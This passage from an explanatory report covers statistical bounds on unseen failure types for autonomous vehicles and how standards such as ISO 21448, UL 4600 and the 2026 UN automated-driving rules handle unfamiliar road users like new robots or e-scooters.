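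P(chance of an unseen kind of failure at the stopping time < ε) ≥ 1 − α

When tested on records of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler uses of Good–Turing. The basic version, like the original estimator, assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. An extension handles test data that differ from real use, but only where the difference is known.

A product launch breaks that assumption. Suppose a company puts delivery robots on the streets on a Monday, and by the end of the week they make up one in 500 road users in the city centre. The estimate from last year's data is still one new kind per 25,000, which is 50 times too low there. New data raise the estimate only briefly, because the first robot adds one to the count of kinds seen once and the second removes it, returning the estimate to about its old value. Tracking launches separately, for example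 through contact with city permit offices and scooter companies, would give better warning of new arrivals.

### What standards and vehicle rules require

ISO 21448 is the main international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, whether from the limits of the technology or from foreseeable misuse. Developers who follow it try to shrink the set of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, with each round of development by looking for triggering conditions that expose a weakness and then fixing the weakness. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) gives five groups of example triggers, one of which includes "non-standard road participants". New kinds of actor are therefore within the standard's scope, although developers can't learn from it which ones to expect.

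*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that the 2019 version added monitoring in the field, but warns that finding enough unknown hazards before launch may be too expensive if there are very many rare ones. For illustration, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once per 100 million miles, so that a car meets one of them every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, about 370 kinds will not have appeared. Even if engineers fixed all the others perfectly, a car would still meet one of the remaining hazards about every 270,000 miles.

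UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Under the standard, developers should keep checking that argument against experience after launch. An unexpected e-scooter would count as evidence against an assumption in the safety case, even if it caused no crash.

The first global rules for fully automated driving, which the United Nations adopted on 24 June 2026, take a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance in use and record safety-relevant data. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. This standard is demanding for new kinds of actors, because a person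 seeing an e-scooter for the first time would probably notice its speed and give it room.

The draft rules set no required detection rate for unknown road users. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the system must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, but the text sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers must describe the conditions the system is built for, including other road users. This flexibility is useful because a fixed list of test objects would soon be out of date, but it leaves regulators without a number to check, such as false alarms per hour or the share of unseen actors a system avoids.

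Working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, show some of the unsettled issues. The drafting group listed remote assistance among the topics the first version does not address. One proposal for the accompanying guidance would expand a passage about new behaviours and traffic in the safety case to cover new "dynamic element types", which would include new kinds of road user. Under another, systems must have strategies, which may include remote help, for following instructions from road-safety officers.

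The rules do not automatically apply in the United States, where most of the robotaxi incidents described above happened. Sidley notes that each country decides how to adopt them. It adds that the United States had no comparable federal regulation as of March 2026 and almost certainly will not copy the UN text into its own rules.
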